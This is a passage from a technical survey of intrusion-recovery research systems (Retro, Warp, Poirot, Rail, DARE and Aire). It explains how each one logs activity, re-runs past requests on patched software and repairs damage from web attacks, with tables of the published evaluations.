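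An attacker can also go underneath the operating system. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations, reports that ransomware groups were deleting backups and attacking the software that runs virtual machines. Attacking that software let them encrypt the disks of many machines at once. Retro would lose its log and checkpoints if it kept them on one of those disks. Keeping a copy on a separately protected system would avoid this, but would require moving up to 150 GB a day.

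The log is also a security risk because it can contain passwords and keys that the machine would otherwise never have stored, and an intruder who gains access to it can read them. Kim and colleagues suggest encrypting the log and asking the administrator for a password before a repair.

### A known intrusion point

Retro includes a tool similar to BackTracker for finding the intrusion point, but the ten tests did not measure how well an administrator could use it. The researchers already knew the intrusion point when they began each repair.

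In practice, an attack may have several possible intrusion points. Mandiant found that one criminal group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which carries out the main attack. In 2025 the median time between the break-in and the handoff was 22 seconds, and the first group often installed the second group's tools in advance. An administrator who named the second group's arrival as the intrusion point could leave the first group's way in untouched.

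Stolen passwords are harder still, because Retro's log, like BackTracker's, does not link the theft to the later login. If Eve logged in with Alice's password, Retro would treat the session as Alice's and preserve it, unless the administrator identified it as a separate attack. For some attacks, Warp, a later system, avoids the search for the attacker's request by starting from the patch for a software flaw.

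### Early detection

Kim and colleagues calculated that a 2 TB disk, which cost about $100 in 2010, would hold more than a year of logs for the conference site but only about two weeks for the heaviest workloads. According to Kutscher, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. With that disk and the heaviest workloads, Retro would have deleted the logs of the start of roughly half of such intrusions before anyone detected them.

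The median for espionage was 122 days, which would require 12 to 18 TB of logs on the busiest machines but less than 500 GB for the conference site. Disks are much larger now, so storage alone need not rule out a long recovery window. But one backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days on network appliances such as VPN gateways, which have too little storage to hold a log like Retro's.

Detection also has to come before the attack affects too much of the machine. The altered login server, for example, creates more real dependencies with every login. Kim and colleagues think this will often be manageable, because most attackers want to stay hidden and sweeping changes are easy to notice. When someone at the presentation asked about an intruder who deliberately tainted everything, Zeldovich said that such activity could itself be a sign of an attack.

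This argument is stronger for spies than for extortionists, who want their victims to notice. Mandiant describes criminal groups that aim for immediate damage and deliberately destroy the means of recovery. But when an attack is noticed quickly, little legitimate work has time to build on the damage. If the checkpoints survive, restoring the latest one loses only a few hours of work, so selective recovery helps less.

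### Using Retro in practice

*Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) begins with a break-in at kernel.org, the website that distributes the Linux kernel. Its administrators noticed the intruder after 17 days, by which time the attack had spread to several servers. They took the site offline for more than a month, reinstalled every suspect server and restored a backup from before the attack, losing everything newer than the backup.

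Retro could not have repaired the whole site, because it works on one machine at a time. DARE extends the method to attacks that spread between machines. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe it as an early prototype in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. Kim considers Retro unsuitable for web applications, where much of what users do happens in browsers that Retro can't observe.

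Even on a single machine, the prototype lacks features that an organisation would need. Users can't work during a repair, and Kim's list of future work includes repairing a running system, performing several repairs and undoing a repair. Retro does take a new snapshot before rolling anything back, so the pre-repair state is not lost.

Kim believes that people have been discouraged from adopting Retro because it changes a machine too readily. After the administrator names an intrusion point, Retro replaces the current files with repaired ones and gives little explanation of the steps in between. He proposes turning the repair into a script that the administrator can read and edit before running it. Retro would build the repaired version separately and change nothing on the machine until the administrator accepts it.

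## Warp: applying a security patch to a web application's past requests

Retro can't start a repair until an administrator names the intrusion point, and it doesn't record what users do in their browsers. Both limits matter for a web application, such as a wiki or an online shop, in which a program on a server answers requests from browsers and keeps its data in a database. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system designed to address both. Warp uses Retro's repair loop but can start from a security patch, the developers' fix for a flaw in their software, so the administrator doesn't have to name an attacker's action.

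### A script in a wiki page

The paper's main example is a company wiki that employees and customers share, where each person may edit only certain pages. The wiki should disable any program code in the text that people submit, but a flaw in one of its source files lets code through.

1. Eve, the attacker, saves a script in a page that anyone can read.
2. Alice opens the page, and her browser runs the script as if it were part of the wiki.
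3. The script sends requests to the wiki with Alice's login. They give Eve access to all of Alice's pages and copy the script into some of them.
4. Alice notices nothing and corrects some text on the page she opened.
5. Eve uses her new access to alter Alice's pages, which other people go on reading and editing.

Security engineers call this cross-site scripting. The requests in steps 3 and 4 reach the server from the same browser with the same login, so an ordinary server log gives no way to tell them apart. Undoing everything Alice's browser sent after step 2 would remove Eve's access but also lose Alice's correction.

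### Running old requests on corrected software

During normal operation, Warp logs each request and the page that the server sent back. It also logs the database queries that the application made for that request, their results, and the source files that it loaded. When the wiki's developers publish a patch for the flaw, the repair proceeds in these steps:

1. The administrator gives Warp the patch, the name of the faulty file and a date from which to apply the correction. By default, Warp goes back to the start of its log.
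2. Warp finds every past request for which the application loaded that file.
3. It runs the application again for each of those requests, with the patched file in place of the faulty one.
4. If the application makes the same queries and returns the same page as before, Warp leaves the request alone.
5. If anything differs, Warp replaces the original effects of the request with the new ones, then looks for later requests that those effects could have changed.

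Chandra and colleagues call this retroactive patching. The table shows how it would deal with the attack on the wiki.

| Recorded event | What happens on the patched wiki |
|---|---|
| Eve saves her script | The wiki stores it as harmless text |
| Alice opens the page | Her browser receives no working script |
| The script gives Eve access to Alice's pages | Nothing sends this request, so Warp undoes its effects |
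| Alice corrects the page | Warp repeats her correction on the repaired page |
| Eve alters Alice's pages | The wiki refuses, because Eve has no access |
| Bob edits an unrelated page | The result is the same, so Warp leaves it alone |

Nobody has to find Eve's request or even know that an attack took place. If the patch is correct, a request that gives the same result with and without the patch did not exploit the flaw. An innocent request may also give a different result, but Warp only substitutes the result that the corrected software would have given. Somebody still has to discover the flaw, and the patch has to arrive before Warp deletes the log of the attack.

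The patch removes only what the flaw made possible. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Eve overwrites a page that says "Welcome!!" with her script. After the repair, the page contains a disabled version of the script rather than the welcome message, because Eve was allowed to edit that page. Someone would have to reverse her edit as they would any other.

A request can give a different result when re-run simply because the application uses the time of day or random numbers. Warp therefore logs the values that such functions return and reuses them during repair. It matches each new call to a recorded one from the same place in the program, in the original order. If this matching fails, Warp has to re-run more. For example, a new session cookie, the token that identifies a logged-in browser, would force it to re-run every page visit that used the old cookie.

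No patch can fix a mistake such as giving the wrong person access to a page, so the administrator has to find the page visit where the mistake happened and use Warp to cancel that visit.

### A database that keeps its past

In the one Retro test with a database, Retro rolled back the whole database file and reran every query. On a site with thousands of users, that would mean repeating everyone's work after an attack on a few of them. Warp adds a "time-travel database" that can restore individual rows to their state at any earlier time. It does this by rewriting the application's queries, so neither the application nor the database software has to change.

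Each row has a start time and an end time, and a change to the row creates a new version. The current version has an end time of infinity. Here are two wiki pages:

| Page | Text | Category | Start time | End time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Welcome message | Science | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Eve's script | Science | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | Eve's script and a later edit | Science | 9 | ∞ |
| 6 | Match results | Sport | 2 | ∞ |

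To roll page 5 back to time 4, Warp deletes the versions that started at time 4 or later and sets the end time of the welcome message to infinity. Page 6 stays as it is, so nobody's work on it needs repeating. Warp can also run an old query on the data as it stood at some time T, by selecting only the rows for which

start time ≤ T ≤ end time

This is useful when a query reads many rows and the repair has changed only some of them. The query gets the repaired values of those rows and, for the others, the values they had when the query first ran.

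Warp also has to work out which old queries a repair could affect. If it treated each table as a single object, a change to one page would seem to affect every query about any page, which is the same kind of false dependency that the shared password file created for Retro. Comparing the queries' wording can miss real dependencies, because one query may change "page 5" while another reads "all pages in Science", and the wording doesn't show that page 5 belongs to Science.

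Warp solves this by dividing tables into partitions based on the columns that an application commonly searches, such as title or category. Whenever a query changes a row, Warp records the row's values in those columns. These records show that repairing page 5 changed something in Science, so Warp re-runs the old queries that looked in Science and skips those that looked only in Sport. A page visit needs repair only if one of its queries now returns a different result. When Warp can't determine which partitions a query used, it treats the query as having used them all.

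Partitions also let Warp detect phantom dependencies, such as the one created by the deleted invoice in the Blastema example. Restoring the invoice changes the partition of unpaid invoices, so Warp re-runs the query that added them up.

A command that changes many rows at once needs more care, because the repair may alter which rows it applies to. Suppose a moderator archived every page in Sport. Earlier, Eve had exploited the flaw to move page 7 into Sport and page 8 out of it, so the command archived pages 6 and 7 when it should have archived 6 and 8. Warp re-runs the command in two steps:

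1. It asks the repaired database which rows the command would now change. The answer is pages 6 and 8.
2. It rolls back the rows from both lists, 6, 7 and 8, to the moment before the command, and then runs the command.

Page 7 returns to its unarchived state, and Warp goes on to check the queries that read any of the three pages.

Taser and Retro require users to stop work during a repair. Warp lets them continue by keeping two generations of the data, which it distinguishes with another pair of columns in each row. Users work in the current generation while Warp builds the repaired one. If a user changes something under repair, Warp repeats the change in the repaired generation. It copies all other changes there unaltered. Near the end, Warp briefly suspends the web server, applies the last few requests and makes the repaired generation the current one.

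The prototype disables foreign keys and does not support transactions made up of several commands, though many businesses would need both features. Chandra and colleagues say the design is compatible with such transactions.

### Replaying Alice's work in a browser

The repaired database gives Alice's browser a clean page, but Warp still has to determine what she would have done with it. Warp can't rely on her original requests, because the script sent some of them and others contain text that she typed around the attacker's text.

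Warp therefore asks users to install a browser extension that records each click and keystroke and sends the record to the server, with labels that connect each request to the page it came from. If a repair changes a page that Alice visited, Warp opens the new version in a browser on the server and repeats her actions there. The new version lacks the script that sent Eve's requests, so Warp undoes them. Alice's clicks produce her requests again, and Warp keeps their effects.

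The extension records which element of the page Alice used, such as a particular button or text box, rather than its position on the screen. Removing an attacker's text can move everything below it, so a click at the old position might land on the wrong button.

For text boxes, Warp merges three versions: the text Alice saw, the text she would have seen without the attack, and the text after her edits. Suppose a page read "Meeting on Monday" and the script added an advertisement at the end. Alice changed Monday to Tuesday and left the advertisement alone. The merged page reads "Meeting on Tuesday" and has no advertisement.

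Users could tamper with the records they send, so the server trusts those records no more than ordinary requests from the same browser. The browser on the server has only that user's cookie and therefore no extra privileges. Each user's record also has its own storage limit, which prevents an attacker who floods the server with browser events from pushing out other people's records. By contrast, an intruder could push out records on a self-securing storage device by filling it.

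### Conflicts that wait for the user

Some actions make no sense on the repaired page. Alice may have corrected a sentence that Eve wrote, or edited a page that Eve created. When Warp can't repeat an action, it stops replaying that user's browser and puts the conflict in a queue. It then continues the rest of the repair, assuming for now that the user's later requests would have been the same.

The next time Alice logs in, the site takes her to a page that explains the conflict. It shows her the page she originally visited, the repaired page and the action that Warp could not repeat. The prototype lets her cancel the whole page visit, and she can then redo by hand anything she wanted to keep. An administrator can make this choice for her.

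Warp doesn't normally raise a conflict just because the repaired page differs from the one the user saw. Suppose an attack had reduced the balance on a customer's bank page from $2,000 to $1,000. Her clicks would still work on the repaired page, so Warp would repeat them, even though she might have acted differently had she known the true balance. Brown and Patterson's email store compares everything it showed the user, but Warp compares what the user saw only if a programmer writes a function to determine which differences matter. The three applications tested had no such functions.

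Users can also ask Warp to undo their own past actions, which could cause conflicts for people who relied on those actions. Warp tries the undo in a separate generation and abandons it if another user would face a conflict, unless the user requesting the undo is resolving a conflict caused by a repair.

Chandra and colleagues measured how much browser replay helps recovery from a cross-site scripting attack on eight users, all of whom edited pages after the attack. The table shows how many of them had to resolve a conflict.

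| What the script did | No extension | Extension without text merging | Full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read pages | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Added text to a page | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Overwrote the page | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the extension, Warp couldn't determine whether the script had done harm, so every victim had a conflict, even when the script had done no harm. When the script overwrote the page, no method could recover the users' edits, because the users had edited text that would not have existed without the attack.

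A public website can't expect all its visitors to install an extension. Warp can tell users without it that they may have received a compromised page, but they must then check their own data for unwanted changes. Chandra and colleagues thought ordinary JavaScript in the site's pages could do the recording instead, but they had not built this.

### Six attacks on MediaWiki

The main tests used MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Five of the six cases were attacks on real flaws, which Warp repaired using patches based on MediaWiki's own fixes. The sixth was an administrator's mistake. Each test had 100 users. In the five attacks, one user was the attacker, three were victims, and the other 96 read and edited pages normally.

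| Case | What happened | Users with conflicts | Page visits re-run | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored script | A script saved in a page adds text to another page | 0 | 14 of 1,007 | 17 s |
| Reflected script | The same, but the script arrives in a request instead of a saved page | 0 | 14 of 1,011 | 18 s |
| SQL injection | An inserted database command changes pages | 0 | 22 of 1,005 | 30 s |
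| Permission error | A user edits pages after receiving access by mistake | 1 | 13 of 1,000 | 11 s |
| Cross-site request forgery | An outside site logs victims in to the attacker's account | 0 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 1,645 s |
| Clickjacking | Victims unknowingly click on a hidden copy of the wiki | 3 | 1,011 of 1,011 | 1,752 s |

Warp repaired all six cases. In the forgery case, the victims thought they were using their own accounts, so Warp had to undo the edits they had made under the attacker's name and repeat them under the victims' own names.

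The conflicts are reasonable. In the clickjacking case, the three victims had not meant to use the wiki at all and would presumably cancel their page visits. In the permission error case, the user lost access to the page she had edited. Warp had already reversed her edit, so she had little to decide.

However, the attacks had few victims and happened in a short period of simulated use. A real attack on a popular wiki could affect many more people over several weeks. Some of them might never log in again, leaving their conflicts unresolved unless an administrator stepped in.

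### Comparison with a taint-based system

A few years after Taser, Goel worked with Akkuş on recovery for web applications (Akkuş and Goel, 2010). They give the example of an electronics retailer that entered the wrong price for a product and had to correct it and cancel all the purchases that depended on it. In their system, an administrator identifies the request that caused the damage, and the software traces taint from it through the database. As in Taser, the system has several policies for deciding which links to follow.

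Chandra and colleagues reproduced four software bugs from Akkuş and Goel's evaluation, in the website publishing system Drupal and the photo album Gallery2. The table shows the false positives. For Akkuş and Goel's system, it gives the results of the best policy that missed no damage in these cases.

| Bug | Akkuş and Goel, no white list | Akkuş and Goel, with white list | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
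| Drupal loses votes | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Drupal loses comments | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery2 removes permissions | 82 | 10 | 0 |
| Gallery2 resizes images | 119 | 0 | 0 |

White-listing the right database tables removed nearly all of the errors. Much of Warp's advantage is therefore that the administrator doesn't have to choose a policy, a white list or a starting request. White lists are riskier after an attack than after a bug, since an attacker could deliberately use a table that the system ignores. Chandra and colleagues say that Akkuş and Goel's system is suitable only for accidental damage, partly for this reason.

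Warp would probably have trouble with the retailer's case. There is no patch for a wrongly entered price, so the administrator would have to find and cancel the page visit that set it. Warp would then repeat the customers' clicks on pages with the right price, and it might confirm orders that they would not have placed at that price. To prevent this, a programmer would need to have written a function that treats a changed price as a conflict.

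### Cost and repair time

Warp reduced the number of page visits a fully loaded server could handle by 24% for reading (from 8.46 to 6.43 per second) and by 27% for editing. Retro slowed its conference site by a similar amount on a single processor core. Pages took 0.21 seconds to load with Warp's browser extension and 0.20 seconds without it.

The log and old row versions took up 3.71 KB for each visit that read a page and 7.34 KB for each visit that edited one. A server that is busy all day would store between 2 and 3.2 GB a day, so a 1 TB disk would give a recovery window of about a year. Users can keep working during a repair, but the site is slower. When a repair ran on the same core, the server handled 24% to 30% fewer visits than with Warp running but no repair.

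Repair time depends mainly on how much Warp has to re-run. Chandra and colleagues repeated the stored-script test with 5,000 users, 50 times as many as before. Warp re-ran 32 of the 50,007 page visits and finished in 56.5 seconds, only about three times as long as in the smaller test. The original visits had taken 8,842 seconds of processor time, more than 150 times as long as the repair. The SQL injection test scaled less well. Its repair took 273 seconds because the inserted command had changed every page on the site, so Warp had many more pages to roll back.

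An early attack also takes longer to repair, because more work follows it. In the table's reflected-script test, the victims' visits came at the end. When the researchers moved them to the beginning, Warp still re-ran 14 page visits, but it checked or repeated 1,800 database queries instead of 258, and the repair took 67 seconds instead of 18.

Repairs using the forgery and clickjacking patches take much longer because these patches change the application's behaviour for everyone. The forgery patch adds a secret value to every login form, and the clickjacking patch adds a line to the header of every page. Nearly every old request therefore gives a different result, whether or not it was part of an attack. Repairing the forgery took 1,645 seconds, although the original visits used 175 seconds of processor time. At that rate, repairing a week in which the server was busy half the time would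 take about a month. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the slowness to their prototype, which they wrote partly in Python and did not optimise.

### Stolen passwords and disclosed data

Warp relies on the log and on the software beneath the application. An attacker who takes control of the web server, the database or the language runtime could falsify the log or make unlogged changes. Patching the application's code would not undo such an attack.

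Stolen passwords are a problem for Warp, as they are for Retro. If Eve's script copies Alice's login details, retroactive patching removes the script but keeps whatever Eve later does as Alice from Eve's own computer. If Alice can say which browsers are hers, Warp can undo actions taken under her account from other browsers. An administrator can also change Alice's password retroactively, so that logins with the old password fail during repair, but this may undo some of her own work.

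Like Retro's log, the browser records can contain passwords, since they include every key a user presses on the site. Besides encryption, Chandra and colleagues suggest altering the replay so that it doesn't need the real password.

If Eve's script read confidential pages and sent their contents elsewhere, Warp can restore the wiki and help identify the affected users, but Eve still has the data. Two later systems use re-execution to find out whether anyone exploited a flaw that disclosed data, and whose data they obtained.

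### Poirot: checking whether anyone used a flaw

In 2012, a flaw at the software-hosting site GitHub allowed any user to replace another user's public key, which controls who can change that user's projects. GitHub fixed the flaw with one line of code but had no good way to find out whether anyone had exploited it, so it disabled every key and asked all its users to confirm theirs. *Efficient Patch-based Auditing for Web Application Vulnerabilities* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) uses this case to introduce Poirot.

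Poirot runs past requests both with and without a patch and reports any that give different results. It needs no old copies of the database, because it answers each query with the result in its log. If the patched application makes a query that isn't in the log, Poirot marks the request as suspicious and stops. It leaves the repair to an administrator or to a system like Warp.

Its main advantage is speed. Warp re-runs every request that loaded a patched file, even if it never used the faulty part. Poirot avoids most of this work in several ways:

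- It records which small blocks of code each request ran, and skips requests that never reached the patched blocks.
- It runs two copies of the application only while they are inside a patched function. If both copies produce the same result, it continues with one.
- It stops once a request has used the patched code for the last time.
- It groups requests that took the same path through the program. For example, if a thousand requests differ only in the user's name, Poirot does the shared calculations once and repeats only the steps that use the name.

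Kim and colleagues tested Poirot with 34 MediaWiki security patches and 100,000 requests modelled on real Wikipedia traffic. For 29 patches, Poirot found in under 0.2 seconds that no request had run the faulty code. The other five patches affected code that every request used. Checking those took 4 to 17 minutes, compared with the roughly 3.4 hours the server originally took to handle the requests. Based on Warp's published speed, they estimated that Warp could take 1.4 days for the same check.

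Poirot found all the attacks that the researchers added to the traffic. It also detected, with no false alarms, attacks on four flaws in the conference-management system HotCRP. These flaws had exposed restricted comments, an anonymous reviewer's identity and acceptance decisions. Poirot works best when a patch only corrects a flaw. The MediaWiki clickjacking patch changes the header of every page, so Poirot marked every request as suspicious.

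### Rail: finding out whose data leaked

Poirot identifies the first suspicious request, but an organisation may need to know exactly which records someone saw. The University of Maryland paid for a year of credit monitoring for 309,079 people after a break-in. An investigation that took about a month then found that the intruder had obtained the data of only a handful of them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2014) cite this case in *Identifying Information Disclosure in Web Applications with Retroactive Auditing*, which presents the Rail system.

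After the administrator corrects the flaw or cancels a mistaken action, Rail replays the affected requests and compares the data the site sends each user with what it sent originally. Rail reports as a leak any data that the site sent originally but not on replay. For example, a student on a homework site might have received staff access by mistake. On replay, without that access, the site refuses to show the student other people's answers, so Rail lists the answers it sent originally.

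This comparison is more sensitive to random values than repair is. Suppose a program creates administrator accounts for Alice, Mallory and Bob, in that order, and gives each a random password. The site's owner later decides that Mallory should never have had an account and removes her from the list. Retro and Warp match random values in their original order, so Bob receives Mallory's password on replay. His recorded logins then fail, and everything he legitimately read looks like a leak. The same mismatch in a Warp repair would probably cause conflicts for Bob and might leave him unable to log in.

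Rail instead requires programmers to label each random value with its purpose, such as "the password for Bob". The value then stays with Bob even if the list changes. Chen and colleagues had to change fewer than 25 lines of code in each of three applications. In a small test on the homework site, Rail correctly reported two leaked items. Without the labels, it reported 16, 14 of them wrong.

They also tested Rail on a longer period of use for each application, with one incident in each.

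| Incident | Items sent to all users | Items reported | False reports | Requests replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student receives staff access to a homework site | 1,121 | 193 | 0 | 16 of 12,366 |
| Attacker steals a surgeon's password for a medical survey site | 3,521 | 197 | 1 | 270 of 8,597 |
| Flaw exposes email addresses on a news site | 23 | 10 | 0 | 833 of 7,763 |

Rail missed no leaks in these tests. In the medical case, the attacker had used the stolen password to create a second account. The administrator only had to cancel the suspicious login, and Rail then reported what the attacker had seen through both accounts. The one false report was the attacker's own account record, which other surgeons had legitimately seen in their list of users.

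Rail reduced a busy server's throughput by up to 22% and stored about 0.5 KB per request, so an organisation could keep these records for a long time. Rail would have helped in a case like Maryland's only if the data had left through the web application, because it has no request to replay when an intruder copies the database directly.

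## DARE and Aire: repair across machines and services

Retro repairs one machine and Warp repairs one website, but an intruder who controls one server can often use it to reach others. In January 2011, administrators at SourceForge, which hosted more than 300,000 open-source projects, discovered an attack that had compromised several of their machines. According to Kim and colleagues, the administrators locked down the servers and reset two million passwords, because they had found attempts to capture passwords and couldn't tell whether any had succeeded. They compared the projects' files with the last backup from before the attack and reinstalled the servers. The recovery took the whole team five days, with no guarantee that they had found everything.

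Repairing each machine separately is not enough when an attack spreads from one to another. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen account to log in to a gateway server, and from there logs in to an internal server. Retro can undo the login on the gateway, but the internal server has a separate log, in which the intruder's session looks like any other login from a trusted machine.

### Linking the logs of several machines

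DARE runs Retro's repair loop on every machine in a cluster and links the machines' action history graphs. Each network connection appears as an object in the graphs of both machines it connects. When a program on the gateway sends data to the internal server, the gateway's graph records a write to that object, and the server's graph records a read from it.

Network addresses and port numbers can't identify an old connection reliably, because computers reuse port numbers. DARE therefore gives each connection random tokens, which the machines include in every packet and store in their logs. If an administrator cancels the intruder's login to the gateway, the repair spreads like this:

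1. The gateway rolls back the login. The intruder's command shell never starts, so it never connects to the internal server.
2. The gateway sends the internal server a "rollback" message with the connection's token.
3. The internal server rolls back its side of the connection and starts repairing whatever used it.
4. The gateway sends a "done" message. The internal server then undoes the intruder's session and its effects, and contacts other machines if the session reached them.

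If a legitimate program used the connection, the two machines reopen it and repeat the exchange. Retro could not do this for Alice's login.

Like Retro, DARE compares old and new network traffic. If a program sends the same data as before, DARE gives it the recorded reply, and the other machine needs no repair. DARE compares the bytes rather than the individual system calls, because data that originally arrived in several pieces may arrive in one piece on a faster network.

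### Marking a server's idle points

Retro can roll a process back only to its start, which is a problem for a daemon, a server program that runs in the background for months. The remote login server usually starts when the machine does, so repairing one login could mean repeating every login since startup. DARE could save copies of the server as it runs, but each copy would take 0.6 seconds and 4 MB.

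DARE instead relies on many daemons returning to the same idle state after each request. A daemon waiting for its next connection is equivalent to one that has just started. The daemon's developer can add a call, `mark_quiescent`, that records each idle point in the log. During repair, DARE restarts the daemon and repeats its work only from the last idle point before the attack.

DARE normally has to repeat everything after the attack as well, because an intruder who took over the daemon could have produced false marks. The exception is a daemon that starts a separate process for each connection and reads no network data in its main process. An intruder can't take over the main process through a connection, so the developer can label its marks as trusted. DARE can then skip work again from the first idle point after the attack.

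Kim and colleagues tested this on two machines with a simplified version of the SourceForge attack. Five legitimate users logged in to the internal server through the gateway, then the attacker logged in, and then five more legitimate logins followed. Each session added a line to a shared log file. Without idle points, DARE repeated all ten legitimate logins and took 3.7 seconds. With trusted idle points, it repeated only the log entries of the five later sessions and took 0.44 seconds.

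The saving should grow with the number of logins before the attack, but Kim and colleagues tested only this one repair, on an early prototype. They did not measure how much DARE slows machines down in normal use. A machine also has to stop its normal work while it is being repaired, and the prototype can't add a connection that should have happened but didn't.

DARE also assumes that one organisation runs all the machines. The repair programs share a secret key, and each accepts any repair request that carries it. Two companies could hardly share such a key, since either could then alter past actions on the other's machines. Kim and colleagues suggested that machines without mutual trust would need unforgeable tokens, a policy on which repair requests to accept, and a way to propose a complete correction to a past message. Aire, which the same researchers published a year later, takes up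 the last two suggestions.

### Aire's repair messages

Aire is for web services run by different organisations. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, give the example of a small company that keeps its customer records with one service and its employee records with another, and manages permissions for both through a third. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the permissions service can give herself access to the employee records and change them. The company then has to repair three systems that it doesn't run.

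In Aire, each service repairs its own data, much as Warp does, and sends corrections to the services it exchanged affected messages with. Those services then repair themselves and send further corrections. No single party could direct the whole repair, because the services don't all trust any one organisation. Aire also doesn't wait until every service is online, since an attacker could hold up the repair by involving a server of her own and keeping it offline.

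To make this possible, Aire attaches an identifier to every request and response during normal operation. A correction names the old message by its identifier and takes one of four forms:

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `replace` | Treat my past request as if it had said this instead |
| `delete` | Treat my past request as if I had never sent it |
| `create` | Treat this new request as if I had sent it in the past |
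| `replace_response` | My past answer to you was wrong, and this is the right one |

An administrator who forgot to remove a former employee from an access list could use `create` to insert the removal at the time it should have happened. The sending and receiving services have no common timeline, so the sender names two of its own earlier requests, and the receiver runs the new one between them. The sender can't specify the new request's order relative to messages from anyone else, but Chandra and colleagues had not found a case that needed this.

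During repair, a re-run program may send another service a request that it didn't send originally, and the repair can't finish without the answer. Aire puts a `create` message in a queue and tells the program that the request timed out, which web programs must handle anyway. When the other service answers, Aire repairs the work again with the real answer.

Chandra and colleagues argue informally that this process ends in the right state. They consider all the messages that the attack affected, in the order in which services received them. Cancelling the attacker's request makes its recipient correct up to that moment. The sender of the next message had received only correct inputs by then, so re-running the work behind that message produces the correct one. The same reasoning applies to each later message. The argument requires every service to be reachable and to accept the corrections it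 receives. Re-running must also not keep changing messages from before the point under repair, so Aire records and reuses values such as random numbers, as Warp does.

### Half-repaired services

Until the corrections have reached every service, some services contain repaired data and others don't, which could confuse programs. To prevent this, Chandra and colleagues propose that a repair should look like ordinary requests from another client using the service at the same time.

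Suppose a storage service holds an object with the value `a`. An attacker changes it to `b`, and a program reads `b`. The service then repairs itself, and the program reads the object again and gets `a`. To the program, this looks as if another client could have written `a` between the two reads. Programs that share data already have to cope with such changes. Later, the program receives a `replace_response` message with `a` as the corrected response to its first read, so that it can repair whatever it did with `b`.

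The rule fails for services with stronger guarantees. A lock service, for example, guarantees that only one program at a time can hold a lock. If a repair gives the lock to a different program, both programs may act as if they hold it until the correction arrives, a situation that ordinary requests could never cause. Chandra and colleagues exclude such tightly connected systems. They argue that web services under separate management are more loosely connected because they can't rely on each other to be available.

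A service that keeps old versions poses a milder problem. If it guarantees that versions are never deleted, a repair can't remove the attacker's version without breaking that guarantee. The solution is to let the history branch. Suppose the versions are a, b, c and d, and the attacker wrote b. The repair keeps the original branch, builds a second one with a, c and d, and makes the second one current, so users can still see what the attacker did.

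Chandra and colleagues examined ten popular services, including Amazon S3, Dropbox and Facebook. All ten let clients make simple changes in which the last write wins, so these operations fit the rule. Five also kept versions and would have had to add branches if they lacked them. Adding branches to the researchers' own spreadsheet application took 44 lines of code. The survey didn't cover how well programs that use these services handle simultaneous changes. A program that already handles them badly would presumably have the same trouble during a repair.

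### Who may ask for an undo

Aire lets outsiders cancel or change past requests to a service, which opens a new way to attack it. If a request's identifier were enough to authorize the change, an intruder who broke into one service could use the identifiers stored there to cancel or rewrite old requests at many others.

Each repair message must therefore carry credentials, such as a password or an access token. Before acting on the message, Aire calls an `authorize` function written by the receiving service's developers. The function receives the type of repair and the old and new versions of the message, and can read the database as it was at the time, for instance to find out who made the original request. Even if the function approves the repair, any replacement request must still pass the service's usual checks when it runs.

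In the tests, the function took 55 lines of code and accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request. Chandra and colleagues suggest that other services could be stricter. For example, a service might require a stronger form of login for repairs than for ordinary requests, or Facebook might refuse repairs from an app whose user has since uninstalled it.

Corrections to responses need a different check, because a server normally waits for clients to contact it. In Aire, the server sends a short token to an address that the client supplied with its original request. The client then connects to the server, checks the server's security certificate and collects the correction. An impostor who sends a token therefore can't pass off a false correction as the server's.

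These checks establish who is asking but not whether an attack took place. Under the rule used in the tests, a thief who has Alice's current token could cancel Alice's legitimate requests. A customer who regrets an order could also ask the supplier to delete it as if an attacker had placed it. The supplier's developers would have to foresee this and, for example, refuse to delete orders that have already shipped. Aire keeps a log of repairs and can repair a request more than once, so a service that accepted a false undo request could probably reverse it.

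A legitimate request can also fail because its credentials have expired. Aire then keeps it in the queue and notifies the application, which can ask the user to log in again.

### Four attacks on connected services

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attack that had spread between web services in this way, so they staged four. The most elaborate used three existing applications totalling 183,000 lines of code: Askbot, a question-and-answer forum; Dpaste, a site for sharing pieces of code; and a service that lets people log in to other sites with a single account. They modelled the attack on a flaw in Facebook's login system.

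An administrator mistakenly leaves a test setting on in the login service, which then confirms any email address. The attacker uses this to join Askbot as someone else and posts a question containing code. Askbot copies the code to Dpaste, where another user downloads it. Askbot later includes the question in its daily email.

The administrator starts the repair by deleting the request that turned the setting on. The login service then sends Askbot a correction withdrawing its confirmation of the address. Askbot removes the false account and the question, and sends Dpaste a `delete` message for the code. The email and the download are external effects, so Aire takes compensating actions. It shows Askbot's administrator what the email should have said, and notifies the user who downloaded the code.

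The timed version of this test had 100 legitimate users, who each posted five questions and viewed the list of questions.

| Service | Requests repaired | Repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 2 of 9 | 0.10 s |
| Askbot | 105 of 2,196 | 84.06 s |
| Dpaste | 1 of 496 | 3.91 s |

Askbot had so much to repair because the attacker posted early and her question appeared in the list that everyone viewed. Repairing the affected 5% of its requests took almost half as long as all the original work, since the prototype re-runs a request about ten times more slowly than it first ran. At that speed, repairing an attack that affected more than about a tenth of requests would take longer than the original work. Users who had seen the question received no correction, because Aire does not work with browsers.

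The other three attacks used the researchers' spreadsheet application, with a central access list that a script copied to two spreadsheet servers, A and B:

- An administrator adds the attacker to the central list by mistake, and she corrupts cells on both servers.
- The administrator lets anyone edit the list, and the attacker adds herself.
- The attacker corrupts a cell on A, and a script copies it to B.

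Aire recovered from all three. In the first case, it had to re-run every request made since the false list arrived, because the servers check the list on each request. Most of these requests had only a false dependency on the change, since the honest users had been on the list all along. Retro could rule out such a dependency by repeating one small lookup, but Aire re-runs the whole request.

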